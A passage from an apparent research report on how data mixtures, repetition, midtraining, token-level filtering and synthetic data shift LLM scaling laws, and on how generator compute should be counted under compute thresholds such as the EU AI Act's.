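Ye and colleagues also tested how training on one domain affects performance on another, using five broad groups of text from the Pile, a public corpus. Most pairs had little effect on each other, but training on dialogue improved performance on internet text, and training on code and mathematics worsened performance on prose. They also continued training an existing 70-million-parameter model on a blend of its original corpus and Python code. The law correctly predicted the share of Python at which the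 model improved at Python without getting worse on the original corpus.

*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) explains why domains interact by treating knowledge as a long list of skills, ordered from common to rare. Common skills, such as basic grammar and arithmetic, appear in every domain, so almost any mixture teaches them. Rare skills each belong to a single domain, and a model can learn only a limited number of them. Raising the share of code makes rare coding skills more frequent in training, and the model learns them at the expense of the rarest skills from other domains. A model also learns a skill better the more often it appears in training, and hard domains need more exposure, which shifts the best mixture towards them. A formula built on these two ideas fitted measured losses better than earlier mixing laws did, with fewer adjustable constants. It is still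 an idealisation, since real domains also share some rare skills.

If this account is right, the best share of code depends on what else the developer wants from the model. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues compared released models and estimated that 15–25% code gives the best balance between coding and language.

### Choosing a mixture is harder than it looks

*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared five ways of choosing a mixture with a baseline that gives every domain an equal share. The models had 160 million parameters and were trained on six sets of domains, from pairs such as books and Stack Exchange up to all seven domains of one corpus. No method beat equal shares on all six sets. The most reliable method did so on five and the least reliable on one. The data mixing law of Ye and colleagues and a plain search over ten mixtures each did so on four. In the worst result, perplexity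 was 6.9 points higher than the baseline's 41.6.

The problem was that the mixing law's coefficients were estimated from too little evidence, not that its formula was wrong. The same type of law explained about 99% of the variation in loss when the team fitted it to a full set of training runs. Fitting the law only to short runs produced a seven-domain mixture with a perplexity of 37.7, compared with 26.4 for equal shares. The team's own method, Aioli, re-estimates the coefficients and adjusts the shares during the run. It beat equal shares on all six sets, but by an average of only 0.27 points.

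The later paper *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) developed the mixing method behind OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It recommends at least 3(m + 1) small runs for m domains. Seven domains would therefore need at least 24 runs, whereas the *Aioli* tests allowed ten. The results suggest that the small models also need a minimum size. Mixture rankings from models with 30 million parameters had a rank correlation of 0.90 with those from 1-billion-parameter models, compared with 0.73 for models with 1 million parameters.

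They also found it better to fit a separate curve for each of their 52 tests than a single curve for the average. The separate curves predicted losses on unseen mixtures with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.87 for the single curve, and led to a better mixture. Averaging the tests first loses information about how different capabilities respond to data.

On a corpus split into 64 domains, their best mixture let a 1-billion-parameter model match the baseline in about a third of the training steps, a multiplier of 3.05. The baseline sampled each domain in proportion to its size. Ye and colleagues used a different baseline and a different measure of success, so their 1.5 is not directly comparable with 3.05. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports gains over other methods in mixture-of-experts models with up to 55 billion parameters, of which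 1.2 billion are active for each token.

### A real mixture: Marin's 200 groups

The experiments above mostly use a few clearly defined domains, while a working mixture can combine many more sources. In a September 2026 post, Held describes the pipeline for the most recent large run of Marin, the open-source project mentioned earlier. It began with 152 datasets holding 18.7 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. A few large datasets, mostly from Ai2, NVIDIA, Hugging Face and a European language-technology project, supply most of the text. The rest comes from many small collections, including mathematics problems, digitised books and records of AI agents at work. The largest dataset is nearly 100 million times the size of the smallest.

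About 23 trillion tokens remain after deduplication and decontamination. A model then sorts the documents by meaning into 40 topics, and a separate scorer assigns each document to one of the five quality bands. Marin sets the band thresholds separately for code, prose and mathematics, so that a good program isn't placed in a low band because it doesn't read like a good essay. Each of the resulting 200 groups has its own sampling weight.

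Marin used its roughly 1,000 small training runs to fit a regression that predicts benchmark scores from the mixture weights. The rule of thumb from *Olmix* gives about 600 runs. The regression guides the final weights, so the mixture depends on the benchmarks that Marin chose to predict. A single figure for the share of code would combine many of these 200 weights and hide whether the code came from the top or bottom band.

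### Why small mixture experiments mislead

The best text is usually scarce, so a large training run has to repeat it. A small experiment may not repeat it at all, which can make its results a poor predictor of how the large run will perform.

Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of excellent encyclopedia articles and makes them 20% of the training mixture. In a test run of 500 million tokens, the model trains on each article once. In the full run of 8 billion tokens, it trains on each article 16 times. It learns much less from the later repetitions, and may start to memorise the articles instead of learning from them. A high share of encyclopedia text will therefore look better in the test run than it turns out to be in the full run.

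In *Repetition Mismatch* (June 2026), Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues measured how far the best data mixture in a short training run can differ from the best mixture in the full run. They mixed 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles with ordinary web text and looked for the mixture that gave the lowest loss on held-out Wikipedia articles. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best Wikipedia share was 85 percentage points higher in a run one-sixteenth as long as the full run. It was at least 85% in the short run and at most 15% in the full run.

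Their remedy is to shrink the scarce dataset along with the run. In the example above, the developer would test with only a sixteenth of the encyclopedia articles, so that the model reads each one 16 times, as it will in the full run. With this correction, a single short experiment came within 10 percentage points of the best mixture. On biomedical abstracts, the error fell from 70 points to 15. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, a single short run did better without the correction. Developers can also get good predictions by running uncorrected experiments at several lengths and extending the trend, but experiments at the two shortest lengths alone used 19% as many tokens as the full run.

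How many times text can usefully be repeated in training depends on the rest of the mixture. An earlier rule of thumb was that a developer could repeat a whole corpus about four times before further passes became less valuable. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models at Apple on mixtures in which only one part was scarce. The scarce part was text in German, French or Swahili, mathematical web pages, or the top slice of a quality filter. The fresh text in the rest of the mixture slows memorisation, so the best number of repetitions rose to 15 or even 20, depending on the size of the model and the dataset.

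They describe the declining value of repetition with a formula for effective data:

D_T = U(1 + r_1(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r_1)))

U is the number of unique tokens in the scarce dataset and r is the number of times the model reads them. The constant r_1 comes from fitting the formula to training runs. When r is small, each pass counts almost fully. As r grows, D_T levels off at (1 + r_1) times U, and further passes add nothing.

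Larger models memorise faster, so scarce text works best as a smaller share of their training data. With 50 million tokens of German, the share that gave the best number of repetitions was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million. Memorisation is also a reason to filter less strictly. In a run of 30 billion tokens, using the top 10% of documents as the scarce text gave a loss of 2.33 on high-quality text, against 2.80 for continually repeating the top 1%.

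Limits on repetition also change the final mixture. When Chen, Murray and colleagues let their method repeat each domain more often, it gave more weight to software development and less to literature. Under the tighter limit, literature had partly replaced code that had run out. A stated share of 10% mathematics could therefore describe very different training sets, depending on whether the model was trained on new text throughout or on the same problems twenty times.

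### Saving the best data for last

Many developers concentrate mathematics, code and other scarce text near the end of the main training run, in a phase called midtraining or cooldown. During a cooldown, the training software makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters, and little text follows that could overwrite what the model learns.

OLMo 3 is a well-documented example because Ai2 published its training data. The base models have 7 and 32 billion parameters. According to Ai2, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the starting pool held about 9.3 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs, code, mathematics problems and encyclopedic text. Ai2 built a mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens from this pool, with more code and mathematics than in its earlier corpora. After training on that mixture, the models went through midtraining on 100 billion tokens of mathematics,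 code, and questions and answers, then a stage for handling long documents, according to the *Olmo 3 Technical Report Summary*.

Ai2 chose the midtraining data by experiment. To judge a candidate source, it continued training a model on 5 billion tokens from that source and 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared the result with that of training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Sources that did well went into full trials of 100 billion tokens, which could show whether the sources interfered with each other.

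Midtraining accounts for about 1.7% of the tokens in these two stages. If half of it were mathematics, that would raise the share of mathematics in the whole run by less than one percentage point. A declaration that gave only overall shares would barely reflect a phase that the developer designed to raise mathematical and coding ability. The mixing laws don't cover this phase either, because they assume a fixed mixture, which Shukor and colleagues list among the limitations of their work.

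The schedule may not exist when training starts. According to Marin's account of its earlier 8-billion-parameter model, nobody planned the phases in advance. The team added better data in a cooldown between 3.78 and 4.78 trillion tokens. It then had more time, so it raised the learning rate again and switched to Nemotron-CC with added code until 11.1 trillion tokens. A second cooldown, with several new datasets, ended at 12.75 trillion. A declaration made before the run would therefore not have matched how the model was trained.

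### Removing a single subject

A developer can also remove a subject from the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured the effect of doing this in terms of compute. They wanted to know whether filtering could keep a model from learning something dangerous, such as how to make a biological weapon. Their models were too small to show such abilities, so they removed medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve everything else, including biology.

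Data filtering usually discards whole documents. Rathi and Radford instead trained a classifier to judge individual tokens, because an otherwise harmless page may contain a few sentences of medicine. In one version of the filter, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker also replaces them in the input. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions of FineWeb-Edu and compared their losses on medical papers, biology papers and papers from other fields.

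The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters and took about 3.9×10^20 FLOP to train at 20 tokens per parameter. With whole documents removed from its training data, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model of roughly 330 million parameters, which would need about one-thirtieth of the compute. With individual tokens removed instead, it matched an unfiltered model of roughly 22 million parameters, which would need less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. That model is smaller than any trained in the study, so the 7,000 figure relies on extending the unfiltered curve below its measured range. Both methods set larger models back further.

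Test scores showed the same pattern. After learning to answer multiple-choice questions, the models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss on MMLU's biology, other science or humanities questions. On health questions that required written answers, the models trained with token filtering were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

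The general curve can therefore be off by a factor of thousands for a specific dangerous capability, even if it is accurate for almost every other subject. A regulator who checked the forecast against MMLU would not notice the error. Someone with access to the model's parameters can also reverse the setback by training the model further on the missing subject. Filtering the training data withstood such attempts about ten times better than a leading method for erasing knowledge from a finished model, but it did not make them impossible.

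Forecasts based on compute can also underestimate a capability. Emphasising a subject that ordinary web text already covers seems to bring moderate gains. NVIDIA's *CLIMB*, for example, reports a 5% improvement over random sampling from optimising a mixture for the social sciences. But where the baseline corpus contains almost nothing on a subject, as with code in C4, adding it can take a model from guessing to real competence at the same compute. Detailed text on weapons is probably closer to the case of code in C4 than to the social sciences. A compute-based forecast of a dangerous capability is therefore cautious only if the developer has not added specialist material, which cannot be determined from the compute figure.

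## What does synthetic data add, and whose compute does it leave out?

A developer who runs short of good text can have a model write more. Mixing this synthetic data with ordinary web text has let small models reach a given loss with a fifth to a tenth of the usual training compute. But the 6ND estimate for the student, the model that learns from the text, excludes the compute used by the generator, the model that writes it. Writing the text can take several times as much compute as training the student on it.

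### Three uses of a generator

Developers use generators in three main ways. They can have a generator rewrite existing documents, for instance by turning a rambling page about bread into clear prose or into questions and answers. They can give it only a topic, such as how yeast works, and have it write a new textbook chapter or a set of exercises. Or they can use distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a stronger model's answers or the probabilities it gives to each possible next token.

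These practices overlap. A new textbook-style chapter takes its facts from the model that generates it, so training on such text from a strong model is partly distillation. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* that even a rewrite can pass on knowledge that the source page lacks. They used SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on good collections of code and mathematics, to rewrite FineWeb-Edu pages. A student model trained only on the rewrites had a loss of 0.53 bits per byte on code and 0.80 on mathematics, compared with 1.04 and 1.33 for the same model trained on the original pages. The team suggests that the student was learning code and mathematics indirectly, through SmolLM2. A developer could truthfully describe this training set as rewritten web pages, and a regulator would then have no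 reason to expect much coding ability from a model trained on it.

Rewriting a text also seems to help when the generator knows little beyond that text. In a second experiment, the team trained generators on 5 billion tokens of web text, used a small set of examples from a stronger model to teach them to rewrite, and had them rewrite the same 5 billion tokens. Student models the same size as their generators, up to 3 billion parameters, reached a lower loss with rewrites in the mixture than with any number of passes over the originals alone.

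### From Phi to rephrased web pages

Microsoft's Phi models made training on synthetic textbooks well known. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes phi-1, a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 6 billion tokens of filtered web text and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Training took four days on eight GPUs. After further training on coding exercises, the model solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. For its successor, phi-1.5, Microsoft added about 20 billion tokens of new textbook-like text on 20,000 chosen topics. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), models wrote all of phi-1.5's training data except 6 billion tokens of filtered code.

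Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, objected that Microsoft's process was opaque and very expensive, because it needed a large model that already knew the subject matter. They also thought it unclear whether the gains came from better text or from choosing topics close to the tests. They instead had Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, paraphrase pages from C4 in passages of up to 300 tokens, because longer passages tended to lose information. It paraphrased in four styles: simple English, Wikipedia-like prose, terse scholarly prose, and questions and answers. They mixed the paraphrases with the original pages in equal parts so that the student model would also learn to handle typos and messy writing.

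Using paraphrases of C4 text sped up training about threefold. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 49.4% on eight general tests, compared with 47.4% for a model trained on the same amount of original text. Doubling the amount of original text gave a score of 47.3%, so the paraphrases provided a benefit that more C4 text did not.

### Which kinds of synthetic text help, and how much of it?

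*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison. The researchers trained more than 1,000 models at Meta, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. They used Mistral-7B to write three kinds of synthetic text: clear Wikipedia-like rewrites of web pages, question-and-answer rewrites, and new textbook chapters seeded with keywords from the web. They trained models on natural text alone, on each kind of synthetic text alone, and on mixtures of natural text and one synthetic kind that were one-third or two-thirds synthetic. They then measured the models' loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 other kinds of English prose.

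In the longer runs, models trained on a mixture with one-third rewritten text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on rewrites learned no faster than those trained on web text, and models trained only on textbook chapters did notably worse. Making textbook chapters a third of the mixture helped once the run passed about 20 billion tokens, but making them two-thirds gave worse results than web text alone. In a finer search over ten proportions from 0% to 100%, the best share of rewritten text was around 30%. The best share of textbook chapters was often below 5% in small runs and rose in larger ones.

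The baseline was unfiltered Common Crawl, which inflates the multiplier. Rewriting text in clear English partly substitutes for quality filtering, so a developer who already filters strictly should expect a smaller gain. Roberts and colleagues saw this when they repeated part of their study on DCLM's data, where rewriting still helped but by less than on FineWeb-Edu. Kang and colleagues also measured only loss on prose, so their results do not cover code, mathematics or benchmark scores. How the text is organised may matter as well. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) reports that planning synthetic textbooks as whole books made them more useful in midtraining, though this result rests on one training run per condition.

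A larger generator doesn't necessarily write better training text. The team at Meta had Llama 3 models of three sizes rewrite the same pages. Text from the 8-billion-parameter model was consistently better than text from the 3-billion-parameter one, but the 70-billion-parameter model brought no further gain, and its Wikipedia-like rewrites were consistently worse. The models trained on this text were small, with 1 billion parameters and 5 billion training tokens. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) similarly found that moving to generators with 12 or 27 billion parameters took 5 to 10 times as much GPU time and lowered performance in most cases, and that the prompt mattered more than the size of the model. The project therefore used SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, to write FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 GPU-hours.

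### Paraphrase the corpus or repeat it?

A developer with a fixed stock of text can either train on it several times or pay for paraphrases. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, compared the two, using models with 14 to 600 million parameters and up to 16 paraphrases of each document. They extended the 2022 loss formula to

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

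D is now the number of fresh tokens, D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens, and η is the value of one of these extra tokens relative to a fresh one. In the fit, η falls as D′ grows, so the total benefit levels off at a ceiling, R, measured as a multiple of the original corpus.

The ceiling drops quickly as models grow, and much faster for paraphrases than for repetition. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the fitted constants give these ceilings, in multiples of the original corpus.

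| Student's parameters | Most that repetition can add | Most that paraphrasing can add |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | about 14 | about 35 |
| 600 million | about 4 | about 0.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | about 1.5 | about 0.03 |

Qin and colleagues' projection, taken literally, implies that paraphrasing is useless for a model with 7 billion parameters. But that is more than ten times the size of any model in their study, and a larger experiment points the other way. Roberts and colleagues trained models with 22 billion parameters on web text, with and without 32% rewrites from the same 1.7-billion-parameter generator. The average loss was 0.983 bits per byte with rewrites and 1.061 without. About a third of this improvement came from a single test set of program code, and the two models were level on C4. Roberts and colleagues also had plenty of fresh text, whereas Qin and colleagues studied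 how much training a fixed corpus can support. Even so, the projection is a poor basis for assuming that rewriting stops helping in large runs.

In this comparison, Qin and colleagues also leave out the compute used to generate the paraphrases, because generation can happen separately and "is not part of the training loop". For their smaller models, the omitted compute is larger than the training compute they counted. A student with 30 million parameters needs about 1.8×10^8 FLOP to train on one token, while a generator with 1.7 billion parameters needs about 6.8×10^9 FLOP, almost 40 times as much, to read a token of the source and write a token of the paraphrase.

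### What the student's compute figure leaves out

A generator only runs forwards, so it needs just 2 of the 6 operations per parameter that training takes for each token. If the student reads each synthetic token once, generation therefore costs

(2 × N_g)/(6 × N_s) = N_g/(3N_s)

times as much as training, where N_g and N_s are the parameter counts of the generator and the student. A generator more than three times the student's size uses more compute than the student's own run.

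Suppose a student model with 8 billion parameters trains once on 1 trillion tokens. Its training compute, estimated as 6ND, is 4.8×10^22 FLOP. A declaration that covers only the student's run would list that figure in every row below.

| How the text is made (illustration) | Compute for generation, in FLOP | Share of the total left out |
|---|---|---|
| A 70-billion-parameter generator writes all of it | 1.4×10^23 | 74% |
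| The same generator rewrites documents of equal length, so it also reads 1 trillion tokens | 2.8×10^23 | 85% |
| The same generator writes ten drafts for each one that the developer keeps | 1.4×10^24 | 97% |
| The same generator writes 30% of the text, and the rest is natural | 4.2×10^22 | 47% |
| A 1.7-billion-parameter generator writes all of it | 3.4×10^21 | 7% |

In the first case, counting only the student's training run leaves out about three-quarters of the total compute. If the student trained on every token four times, the missing share would fall to 42%. Training the generator took far more compute than generating the data or training the student. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, about the length of Llama 3.1's run, takes 6.3×10^24 FLOP, some 130 times the student's 6ND.

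Counting the compute used to generate synthetic text shrinks the reported speed-ups. In *Rephrasing the Web*, a threefold speed-up for the 1.3-billion-parameter student means replacing a run of 300 billion tokens (2.3×10^21 FLOP) with one of 100 billion (0.8×10^21). Half of those 100 billion tokens are paraphrases, and a 7-billion-parameter model uses another 1.4×10^21 FLOP to read 50 billion tokens and write 50 billion. The total is about 2.2×10^21, so nearly the whole saving disappears if the text is used for only one run. For a 1-billion-parameter student in Meta's study, including the generator's compute would cut the speed-up from between 5 and 10 times to roughly between 2 and 4. However, developers can reuse the text to train many models, which spreads the generator's compute across them.

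Roberts and colleagues include the compute used to generate synthetic data in their formula. They count 4 operations per generator parameter for every rewritten token, 2 for reading and 2 for writing, and look for the mixture with the lowest loss at a fixed total compute budget. At 3×10^18 FLOP, the best share of rewrites was under 10%, because students at that scale are small and rewriting takes a lot of compute by comparison. At 10^22 FLOP, the best share was 32%, and generation took less than 2% of the total compute. The formula still leaves out the generator's training, which took about 1.1×10^23 FLOP, more than ten times the budget of the largest student.

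Whether synthetic text seems to help can depend on how its training compute is counted. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) tested synthetic data from simple rules, such as nested brackets, which some developers use to prepare a model before training it on ordinary text. Adding this preparation on top of the normal budget helped models that were then trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of natural language, but not those trained on 1 billion. The preparation never beat spending the whole budget on natural text when it came out of that same budget.

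### Ways to count the generator

A regulator could leave out the generator's compute. Anyone who knows the student's parameters and tokens could then check the declared figure, and a developer who downloads a public dataset wouldn't have to find out which model wrote it. Existing compute-to-capability curves are also mostly based on the student's compute alone. A forecaster who put the total from the first row of the table into such a curve would treat the student's run as almost four times as large as it was, which is right only if the synthetic text has a compute multiplier of about four. But this option rewards developers for moving work out of the training run. If a treaty capped declared compute at 10^23 FLOP, the developer in the illustration could stay under the cap while using nearly twice that much.

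Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data closes most of this gap, and the European Union's AI Act takes this approach. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers count the forward passes that produced any synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. This includes text they discard, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. Compute used for failed experiments does not count if the developer throws away the results.

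The European Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. This is reasonable for a page that happens to contain a chatbot's answer, but it also lets a developer train on all of FinePhrase without counting any of the compute used to generate it. The exemption could tempt a company to publish its synthetic data before training on it. A developer who buys text from another company's closed model may also not know the model's parameter count, which is needed to calculate 2N_g.

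Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data makes the compute total more complete, but not necessarily a better guide to capability. In Meta's test, rewriting text with the 70-billion-parameter model took almost nine times as much compute as with the 8-billion-parameter one, but the models trained on the rewritten text were no better. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, recommends that developers leave out discarded versions of a model because no information from them enters the final model. The same reasoning would exclude discarded samples. But choosing the best 10 of 100 samples may be what makes the text good, which is the Commission's reason for counting all 100.

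The third option is to add a share of the compute used to train the generator. The case for this is strongest in distillation, where the student gets abilities that someone else used compute to create. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that distillation and other ways of reusing models could let developers match a model's abilities using roughly a tenth of the compute, and treats this as a way around legal thresholds. That estimate assumes students about ten times smaller than their teachers, so it is only a rough guide.

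It is hard to decide how much of the generator's training compute to charge to the student. If the 70-billion-parameter generator in the illustration produces 100 trillion tokens over its lifetime, a student trained on one trillion of them would be charged 1% of the generator's training compute, or 6.3×10^22 FLOP. But nobody knows a generator's lifetime output while it is still in use. Charging the full amount to every student avoids having to estimate that output, but it gives small models very large totals. An 8-billion-parameter model would have a declared total of about 6.5×10^24 FLOP, two-thirds of the way to the European threshold, and so would every other small model trained on the same generator's text. The generator may also have learned from an earlier generator, whose training would then need to be counted too. The European Commission lets developers leave out the training of parent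 models in distillation.

Capability forecasts would probably benefit most if developers reported the student's compute and the generation compute separately and named the generator. Forecasters could then put the student's compute into an existing curve and use the other two facts to judge how far the student might exceed it. They could not do this with a combined total, and the share of synthetic text would not tell them whether the generator was a small paraphraser or one of the strongest models available.

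### What a generator loses and passes on

Text from one model tends to be more uniform than text from millions of people. This raises the worry of model collapse, in which rare words and facts gradually disappear as each generation of models learns from the output of the last. Some theoretical work predicts harm after a single round of training, even when only 1% of the data is synthetic. Kang and colleagues found a slightly narrower range of words in their synthetic text, but models trained on mixtures with rewritten pages showed no sign of collapse. Models trained on synthetic textbook chapters had higher loss, as predicted, especially in small runs. The study covers only one round, so it cannot rule out slower damage over several.

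The generator's errors are harder to see in a loss figure. A rewrite can drop or distort a fact, and a new textbook chapter can present an invented one as true. The developers of Phi-4, a later model in Microsoft's series, acknowledge that training on synthetic text can weaken a model's knowledge of facts and make it more likely to invent them. The clear, orderly style that makes synthetic text easy to learn from may also make such errors easier to learn. Meta's team did not check its generated text for factual accuracy or bias.

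Little of this evidence comes from the companies with the most capable models. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) list synthetic data among the reasons the link between compute and capability has weakened. They based much of their advice on informal conversations with employees of AI companies, because China's DeepSeek was the only leading developer of reasoning models that had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute.

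DatologyAI prepared the training data for Arcee's open model Trinity Large and generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for it, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text and 800 billion of code. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) calls this one of the largest publicly documented efforts to generate synthetic data. Generating that much text would take about 1.1×10^23 FLOP with a 7-billion-parameter model and ten times as much with a 70-billion-parameter one. That compute belongs to DatologyAI, while Arcee is the company that would declare the model.

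## Do the gains last as training runs grow?

The controlled experiments described so far used less than 10^23 FLOP, while the largest training runs use several thousand times as much. A forecaster who applies a compute multiplier from these experiments to the largest runs assumes that it stays the same. But a difference between two scaling curves that is barely detectable in small runs can wipe out a fourfold gain in large runs or nearly double it. The evidence suggests that strict filtering becomes less valuable as a developer runs out of good text, while removing duplicates may become more valuable as models grow.

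### How a multiplier changes with compute

Suppose a developer trains models on two corpora, A and B, at several compute budgets. Leaving out the irreducible part of the loss, the two curves are

L_A = k_A C^(−γ_A) and L_B = k_B C^(−γ_B)

The constant k sets the height of each curve and γ sets how steeply it falls. A's compute multiplier over B, M, is the value that makes the two losses equal:

k_B (MC)^(−γ_B) = k_A C^(−γ_A)

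Solving for M gives

M = (k_B/k_A)^(1/γ_B) × C^(γ_A/γ_B − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the multiplier is the same at every scale. Otherwise it changes with C. For example, suppose the multiplier for A over B is 4 at 10^20 FLOP, and the exponents are 0.048 for A and 0.050 for B. The multiplier is then proportional to C^(−0.04) and falls to about 2.3 by 10^26 FLOP. If A's exponent were 0.045, the multiplier would fall to about 1 over the same range, leaving no gain. If it were 0.052, the multiplier would grow to about 7.

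Differences this small are hard to measure. If two losses fall with compute at exponents of 0.048 and 0.050, their ratio changes by only 0.9% between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP. A developer whose loss measurements are off by 1% could not tell whether the gain is shrinking, holding steady or growing.

A and B may also differ in irreducible loss. If A's is lower, its multiplier eventually grows without limit. If A's is higher, B eventually overtakes it.

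### A formula in which the gain never fades

*Scaling Laws Revisited*, the paper that adds data quality to the 2022 formula, describes a case in which the multiplier stays constant. Its formula is

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^δ) + E

In this formula, Q is 1 for clean text and falls towards 0 as more of the text is corrupted, and δ sets how much quality matters. Quality changes the size of the data penalty but not the exponent β. D tokens of quality Q have the same effect as D × Q^(δ/β) clean tokens. The factor Q^(δ/β) is the same for small and large runs, so the compute multiplier is also the same.

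To test the formula, the team corrupted the web corpus C4 by replacing half of the tokens in some documents with random ones. They tried seven levels of quality, from none of the documents corrupted to half of them, on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens. Both β and δ came out at about 0.40, so corrupting half of the documents did about as much harm as removing half of the tokens. In a similar experiment on translation from English to German, corrupting half of the examples did about as much harm as removing a little under 40% of them.

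The formula fitted well over a hundredfold range of data. But the team used only one small model for each task, so they could not test whether quality also affects the penalty for limited model size. Random tokens are also a poor stand-in for the text a filter removes. A filter that discards advertisements and keeps recipes changes the topics in the training data as well as how clean the text is.

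### QualityPajama: curves that cross

In a much larger experiment, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that real data preparation changes the exponents too. For *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, they built 23 versions of a Common Crawl corpus, together called QualityPajama. They made 14 versions with filters and deduplication, and the other nine contained text rewritten by a model, alone or mixed with natural text. They trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted the 2022 formula separately to each dataset.

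All five constants changed with the dataset. Datasets with a larger α, which makes the size penalty shrink faster, also tended to have a larger A, which makes it start higher. Across the filtered datasets, the rank correlation was 0.88 between α and A and 0.96 between β and B. Because curves that started higher tended to fall faster, the fitted curves often crossed, and the best dataset for a small run was often not the best for a large one. The ranking also depended on whether the developer was limited by compute, data or model size.

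The correlations call for some caution, because uncertain fits produce the same pattern. If the measurements cover a short range, a slightly steeper curve that starts higher passes through nearly the same points. The team checked this by refitting the data with a more stable method, and the differences between datasets remained.

The choice of test text also mattered. When the team ranked the 14 filtered datasets by any one of the fitted constants, the rankings from different test sets had an average correlation of only 0.3 to 0.5. For the rewritten datasets, the correlation was between 0.54 and 0.91. A developer may therefore choose a different filter when testing on encyclopedia articles than when testing on novels.

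Mixing rewritten and natural text beat using either alone, but the best proportions changed with compute. In one comparison, the fitted loss curve levelled off at 1.41 for a mixture with one-third question-and-answer rewrites and at 1.53 for a mixture with two-thirds. The two-thirds mixture's loss fell faster towards its limit, so neither mixture was best at every scale.

### Does better data call for a larger model?

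The exponents also determine how a developer should split a growing compute budget between parameters and tokens. The 2020 and 2022 scaling laws implied very different splits, and in 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek suggested that data quality was part of the reason. It had found that with better data, more of any extra compute should go into a larger model and less into additional tokens.

The surveys *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) and *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) list the exponents from the three studies. The table compares them with the exponents for two datasets from QualityPajama. The last column shows how much larger the best model becomes when compute grows a million-fold.

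| Study or dataset | Best model size grows as | Best number of tokens grows as | Growth in model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | about 24,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | about 580 times |
| DeepSeek, 2024 | C^0.52 | C^0.48 | about 1,400 times |
| QualityPajama, before its main filters | C^0.48 | C^0.52 | about 730 times |
| QualityPajama, offensive pages removed | C^0.30 | C^0.70 | about 62 times |

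QualityPajama's results conflict with DeepSeek's observation, because filtering shifted the best split of compute towards more tokens and a smaller model. At the compute used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, about 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the best number of parameters differed between datasets by a factor of up to 14, the best number of tokens by up to 13, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters by up to 182.

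Much of that gap comes from extrapolation. No QualityPajama run on filtered text used more than about 2×10^21 FLOP. Between that budget and Llama's, the exponents in the last two rows alone push the recommended ratios apart by a factor of 34. It would be surprising if removing offensive pages changed the best model so drastically, and nobody has trained the large models that would test it. Together, the two studies show that a split that suits one corpus may waste compute on another, but they don't establish which way better data shifts the split.

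### Can deduplication save 99% of the compute?

In QualityPajama, Ardalani and colleagues report that removing exact duplicates cut the dataset to 83% of its size and made training 100 times more efficient. They report a 300-fold gain when they also removed near-duplicates, which are pages that share at least 70% of their word pairs. Having 17% less text to train on would by itself account for only a 1.2-fold gain.

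These gains are far larger than the multipliers in other controlled experiments. Apple's best filter had the same effect as using 4.7 times the compute, on average. In experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, deduplication only slightly shifted the line relating general loss to task loss. There are several reasons to doubt the larger figures.

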